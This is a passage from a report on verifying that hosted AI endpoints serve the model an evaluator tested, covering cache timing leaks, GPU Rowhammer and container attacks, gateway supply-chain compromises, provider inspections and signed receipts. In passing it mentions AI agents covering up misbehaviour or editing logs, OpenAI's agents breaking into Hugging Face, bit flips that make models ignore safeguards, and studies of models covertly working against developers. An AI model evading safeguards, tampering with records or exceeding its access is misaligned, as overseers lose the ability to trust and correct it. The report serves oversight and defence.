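A stranger could have used such a cache to confirm that somebody was running a public benchmark. Reading a secret question is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess also went into the cache and could produce a match later, so they couldn't simply repeat a measurement. Short questions are safer still, because the signal faded in prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Heavy traffic can also make the timing differences harder to detect, the subject of *Characterizing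 Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026). The most exposed items are probably those with a long public template and one short secret part.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why these caches leak. The software cuts a prompt into blocks and labels each one with a hash of its tokens and the previous label:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j).$$

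Two prompts get the same labels up to the first block where they differ, even if different customers sent them. If the provider added a secret code for each customer to the first hash, every later label would also change, and one customer's prompts would no longer match another's. An evaluator can get much the same protection by starting each prompt with a random string. An agent task resends the whole conversation at every step, so the evaluator can keep the same string for the whole task and still reuse its own cached text. Because the string changes the prompt, the evaluator should check on a few items that the string doesn't affect the score.

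*CachePrune* (2026) describes a compromise in which customers share only the cached text that the software classifies as harmless. This may not suit evaluators, because a secret test question contains no obviously private information.

Gateways can undo a provider's separation of customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. In OpenRouter's default mode, different customers shared a cache at all three providers, because OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, which then treated all OpenRouter customers as one organisation. At Groq, every reply that reported a count of cached tokens showed a match with the other customer's prompt. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed a match, but the prompts were random, so even a few matches are good evidence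 of sharing. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025 and reports no fix.

Using their own keys has a drawback for evaluators, because OpenRouter's shared account also hides from the provider which customer sent a request.

### Memory errors caused by a neighbour

Some cloud services let several customers take turns running their own programs on one GPU. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one of these customers could ruin another's model with a Rowhammer attack, which accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Flipping a single bit in each of five image-recognition models reduced their accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

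One bit can do this much damage because some of the bits in a 16-bit weight store an exponent of two. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

An evaluator would notice an accuracy of 0.1%, but later attacks allow subtler changes. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits to gain control of a GPU's entire memory. They copied a language model's weights and altered the matrix multiplication code. An attacker with this much control could presumably also read test questions or change individual answers. *GPUBreach* also cites earlier work in which bit flips made language models ignore their safeguards. In a safety test, such an attack would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

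GPUHammer and GPUBreach both require error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair single-bit flips. It slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. Two cloud companies had it off by default on the GPUs the researchers checked.

NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on, but this no longer stops every attack. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, they could crash the GPU about once an hour. After four days of preparation, they could also take control of the whole machine in a few minutes. They rented three other types of GPU from a cloud company that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

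These attacks work on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers found most of 25 such GPUs vulnerable to two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but couldn't compromise cards with newer GDDR memory. GPUThor also failed in tests on GPUs with HBM, the memory in data-centre chips such as the H100. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, and ordinary API customers can only send prompts. A commercial endpoint for a large model is therefore a poor target. An evaluator who rents part of a cheap A6000 to run a reference copy of the model is at more risk.

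### Escaping from a container

Attackers may not need to flip any bits if only a *container* separates them from other customers. A container packages a program with its files but shares the host's operating system. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA toolkit that connects containers to GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could use the flaw to take full control of the host, then read or change the data and models of every other customer on it.

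The flaw affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in the next one. Wiz had found a similar flaw the year before, so it recommends backing containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Evaluators can't see from outside which version a host runs, but they can ask whether other customers may upload their own containers and, if so, what separates those customers from the model under test.

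### What a gateway can see and change

A gateway handles every prompt and reply in readable form, even if the connections on both sides of it are encrypted. Whoever controls it can save the prompts, add instructions, switch to another model or edit the replies. Evaluators can avoid trusting a gateway company by running gateway software themselves, but they must still trust the software's publisher.

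Intermediaries can themselves be compromised, as LiteLLM was twice in 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions were on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They collected cloud credentials and other secrets (ITPro, *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*). Security researchers later linked a stolen archive from the March attack to almost 2,500 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

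LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed packages and a publishing account tied to one office laptop among the new precautions. But in May somebody at the project put a master key in a public file. The team flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that an attacker used this key in October to get more credentials. LiteLLM had also relaxed its approval rules that week. On 21 October the attacker released a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in under two hours. Its packages had valid signatures, so checking signatures would not have protected users.

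The October malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. It searched the gateway's database for the keys to model providers. The reports describe theft but no altered replies. However, the malware also loaded tools that an attacker could have used to run more code, and so to read test items or change scores.

A thief who steals an evaluator's key can spend the evaluator's money. This is worse if a developer has given the evaluator a version of the model without safeguards, because the thief can use that too. Evaluators should therefore create a new key for each evaluation, set a spending limit and cancel the key afterwards. Evaluators who kept to one reviewed version would also have avoided the October release.

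Transcripts can also leak secrets. LiteLLM found that Claude Code includes a user's GitHub access token in the body of a response under some conditions, and a gateway that logs responses will then store the token. Before sharing transcripts, anyone who tests coding agents should search them for such tokens.

### What the cloud operator can do

The operator controls the *hypervisor*, the program that creates virtual machines and gives each one its memory. Without a TEE, the hypervisor can read and change that memory, including the weights, the prompts and the replies. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine has to hold the decryption key in memory while it runs. The operator could copy the test questions, swap the weights or edit an answer before it leaves the machine, and the evaluator would see nothing unusual. A TEE is meant to block this access, but the operator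 would still know who rented the machine and when it was busy.

A large cloud company has little reason to tamper with a customer's test of someone else's model, and it would lose a lot of business if customers found out. Its incentives are different if it developed the model or has invested in the developer. The evaluator should then also consider where the evaluation script runs, because that machine holds all the questions and the answer key. Running the script on another company's cloud, or on the evaluator's own computer, costs very little.

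### How much isolation to buy

The table lists the measures roughly in order of increasing cost and strength. They can be combined, and a stronger measure doesn't always protect against everything a weaker one does. For example, a dedicated instance behind a gateway still exposes every prompt to the gateway.

| Measure | What it removes | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account and key for each evaluation | Cache sharing, if the provider separates accounts; some of the damage from a stolen key | Gateway, attacks on the host, operator | Almost nothing |
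| Caching switched off | Leaks through reply times | Gateway, attacks on the host, operator | Slower replies and no discount on repeated text |
| Direct connection to the provider | Gateway | Other tenants, operator | No automatic fallback |
| Dedicated instance: a copy of the model that serves only the evaluator | Other customers' requests in the same cache and batch | Other programs on the GPU or host, operator | Payment for idle time |
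| Whole GPU | Memory attacks from programs on the same GPU | Another tenant who takes over the host, operator | Payment for unused capacity |
| Single-tenant host | Other tenants on the machine | Operator | Rent for the whole machine |
| Evaluator's own hardware | Operator | Malicious software or weights, break-ins, the evaluator's own mistakes | Equipment and staff; possible only with the weights |

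If another company serves the model, that company can still read the questions and change the replies under every measure except the last.

Most evaluators should start with a separate key and a direct connection. Both are cheap, and stolen gateway credentials are known to have affected far more organisations than cache leaks or GPU memory attacks. Switching off caching is harder to justify if the provider already separates customers' caches. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, resending the conversation at every step uses about 2.55 million input tokens per task. At $2 per million, 500 tasks would cost about $2,550 without caching, or about $345 with the 90% discount on cached tokens that OpenAI has offered on some models.

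Whole GPUs and single-tenant hosts make more sense for a reference copy, or for secret test items that would be dangerous or expensive to lose. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar note that NVIDIA's MIG feature, which divides a GPU's memory between customers, also blocks GPUHammer. An evaluator with a small model may therefore not need a whole GPU.

A dedicated instance may not behave like the public service. Its batches contain only the evaluator's requests, so rounding can differ, and the provider may have given it different filters, limits or software. Testing it could also miss a fault that affects only the public servers. The provider also learns from the request for a dedicated instance that this customer is unusual. If the claim is about what ordinary customers receive, the evaluator should test the public endpoint and accept weaker isolation.

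An evaluator who needs a dedicated instance for secret items can compare it with the public endpoint on items that are already public. If the evaluator sends 200 public items to both endpoints and they disagree on 20, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about 4 points. This comparison can detect a filter that blocks a tenth of the questions on one endpoint, but probably not a change from 16-bit to 8-bit weights.

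## Inspection, records and access at the provider

An inspector with access to the provider's records can compare the configurations of a dedicated instance and the public endpoint to see whether they have the same filters, without running 200 test items. The records also cover other customers and dates when the evaluator sent no requests. But the provider wrote them, so the inspector has to check each one against other evidence.

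### What replies can't show

A *deployment record* lists which software and weights file went to which servers, and when. *Routing rules* determine which servers and which model receive a request. The provider also stores its system prompts, chat templates, filter settings and any rules that treat some accounts differently. A *change log* records who changed each of these and when.

Change logs matter most when the evaluation took place before release. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (versions saved during training) since GPT-4. If the developer trains the model further after such a test, the score applies to a version that customers may never use. Comparing hashes of the tested and released weights would show whether they differ, and the change log would help explain why.

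### An inspection in order

Suppose host B, which scored 4 points below host A on the coding questions, agrees to an inspection. The evaluator can use its log of the 500 requests, which includes times and request identifiers, to decide what to ask for.

| Step | Ask for | Check it against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the test | The server, model version and routing rule for each request | Times, identifiers and token counts in the evaluator's log |
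| 2. Identify the weights | The hash each of those servers recorded when it loaded the weights | A hash that the inspector computes from the file on the server, and the hash expected for model X |
| 3. Rebuild the prompts | The full text that reached the model for 20 requests | The billed token counts, and a reference copy's replies to the same text |
| 4. Review the filters | Filter versions, settings and a list of blocked or redirected requests | Refusals and refusal codes in the evaluator's log |
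| 5. Look for special treatment | Every rule that depends on the account, and the settings applied to the evaluator | Settings for the evaluator's unlinked account and for randomly chosen customers |
| 6. Follow the changes | Every change to these items since the test | Server restart times and daily scores on control questions |
| 7. Talk to staff | Private conversations with the engineers who run the service | Incident reports, and what other engineers said |

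The inspector should use the request identifiers to find the servers that answered the test, because a random check of servers can easily miss the ones that matter. If 10 of 200 servers ran a different model, checking 20 at random would miss all 10 about a third of the time. As with log sampling, the host should preserve its records before it learns which requests the inspector will pick.

Host B advertises 8-bit weights, so its file won't have the same hash as the 16-bit download. The inspector can ask for the conversion script, run it on the published weights and compare the result with host B's file. A match doesn't prove that the server had that file loaded in September. Watching a restart would show what the server loads now, and recomputing some of the logged replies would provide evidence about the test.

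Special treatment of evaluators may be hard to find by reading the routing rules. A rule for "verified organisations" could favour an evaluator without naming it. The host could also recognise benchmark questions with a classifier inside an ordinary-looking filter. The inspector can test for this by sending benchmark questions and ordinary requests through a copy of the routing software and comparing where they go.

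A host could also leave some of its servers out of the records. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses of chips from looking for undeclared ones, and suggest comparing declared use with a total estimated from measurements such as power consumption. A simpler version might work for host B. Suppose it declares ten servers for model X, each able to generate at most 1,000 tokens per second, or 864 million tokens a day for all ten. If host B billed customers for 1.5 billion output tokens from X in one day, at least 636 million came from somewhere else, perhaps another company's API.

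Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but they are unsure how well either would work. The success of interviews depends on how well staff can lie, and the success of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are to the provider. A substitution scheme that twenty engineers maintain is therefore much riskier for a provider than a one-line rule that only two know about.

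### How an inspection can miss things

An inspection reveals little about how the provider runs its system on other days. The provider could remove a routing rule before the visit and restore it afterwards, and if the engineers who make these changes can also edit the change log, it might contain no record of either step. Unannounced return visits would make this harder, as would a daily commitment to the log's contents that the provider couldn't later revise.

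A provider's AI agents, as well as its staff, may be able to edit the records. The *Updates* list from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, includes an October 2026 post on AI systems that cover up misbehaviour. METR recommends treating the tools that monitor such systems as security-critical infrastructure. If AI agents maintain the provider's servers, the inspector should ask whether those agents can also write to the logs.

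Inspectors may also have more records than they can read. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI's systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Inspecting 500 known requests is a much smaller job, which is a good reason to keep the question narrow.

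### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

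Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its examiner.

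METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

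METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports under narrower terms. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check for themselves.

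### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is much more restrictive than Altman promised.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
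- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two have not yet agreed the scope of another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

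The blogger thezvi quotes a further condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This condition would matter a lot in step 7 of the inspection. If an engineer mentioned a rule for testers' accounts, the inspector couldn't publish that until the provider confirmed it or the inspector found the rule.

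### Would any of this cover the serving stack?

OpenAI's published terms don't guarantee assessors the access they would need to check which model customers get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of resources for assessors, which includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. The source code might include the inference software. But none of the four assignments is to find out whether customers get the model that evaluators tested, and none of the terms thezvi quotes mentions routing rules or hashes of deployed weights.

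METR has a better chance at Anthropic because its access there is general. If Anthropic's risk assessors can read deployment records, METR may be able to as well. The ban on customer data would stop METR from recomputing a sample of ordinary customers' replies, but METR could still compare configurations and hashes, which contain no customer data.

Evaluators also vary in their independence from the companies they assess. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it discloses in *Featured Research* that AI companies give it access and tokens. thezvi compares Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. OpenAI also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside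 collaboration, and he worries that this will discourage others from talking to assessors.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That seems right if the investigation is meant to support a claim that OpenAI has nothing to hide. For a narrow question, such as whether two hashes match, who chose the inspector matters less, as long as the inspector can choose which servers to inspect.

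### The providers' case for limits

Anthropic argues that some safety information, such as details of its computing power and training, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anyone with a filter's full rules could work out how to word a dangerous request to get past it. Attackers can also target inspectors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

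Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a hole in a filter, which attackers could use until OpenAI closed it, but less so for a rule that gives testers a different model, because publishing the rule wouldn't help an attacker much.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks the timing and depth of outside assessments should depend on the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

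These arguments justify limits on access to filters and training methods, but they are weak grounds for refusing to confirm which weights customers get. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and comparing two hashes requires no knowledge of the architecture. Anthropic could let METR compare hashes and keep all three of its exclusions.

### Powers to demand access

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent, either to judge compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

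Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model through APIs or further technical means. API access alone would leave the Commission with the same uncertainties as any other evaluator. The further means could probably include deployment records, although the article doesn't list them. In the Act, "provider" means whoever puts a model on the European market, normally its developer, so a company that only hosts someone else's open weights may fall outside the article. The power has applied only since 2 August 2026, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation under it.

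Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. These audits will be more useful for checking endpoints if they cover the whole year rather than a single day. An auditor who looked at one day's configuration would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, but one who read the year's change log could at least have asked about the load-balancing change that made it worse.

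### Signed receipts

An evaluator who can't visit the provider could still ask it to sign its replies. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add signatures to existing APIs:

1. The evaluator adds a field to the request that asks for a signature and contains a nonce. The evaluator can mark the signature as required, so that a service that can't sign should return an error.
2. The *issuer*, usually the provider, puts the request into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and hashes it with the nonce.
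3. The issuer hashes the response and signs the two hashes together.
4. The evaluator recomputes both hashes and checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

Leaving out some details, the receipt is

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{issuer}}\big(H(\text{request}, \text{nonce}),\ H(\text{response})\big).$$

The signature covers the whole response object, including the model name if there is one. An evaluator could therefore prove to others that the provider labelled a particular answer as coming from model X.

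Many APIs send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i, \text{piece}_i)),$$

where $c_0$ depends on the request. The issuer signs the last value. If somebody between the provider and the evaluator removes, changes or reorders a piece, the evaluator's final value won't match. This would catch a gateway that cut an exploit from the end of an answer, but not a provider that cut it before signing.

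Some intermediaries change requests for legitimate reasons. Suppose a gateway adds a system prompt to a request, changing its hash from $A$ to $B$. The gateway signs a receipt linking $A$ to $B$. The provider signs its original reply, which has hash $C$. If the gateway then removes a passage from the reply, changing its hash to $D$, it signs another receipt linking $C$ to $D$. The evaluator checks that $A$ matches the request it sent, that $D$ matches the reply it received, and that companies it trusts signed every step from $A$ to $D$. If there are several gateways, each adds its own receipts.

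The hashes don't show what the gateway added or removed. Guan also states that a receipt doesn't establish which weights or hardware the provider used, or rule out hidden prompts. A dishonest host could answer with a cheaper model, label the reply "model X" and sign it, and every check would pass, because the receipt would prove only that the host made the claim. Guan's prototype has run only in local tests with simulated services, so it's unclear how well the scheme would work on a commercial endpoint.

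Receipts would be more useful when combined with an inspection. If the gateway's records list an added system prompt, the inspector can add that prompt to the original request, hash the result and compare the hash with $B$. The check would fail if the gateway's operator had deleted an embarrassing instruction from the records after the test. To pass, the operator would have had to sign a false hash during the test, before knowing that anyone would inspect the gateway.
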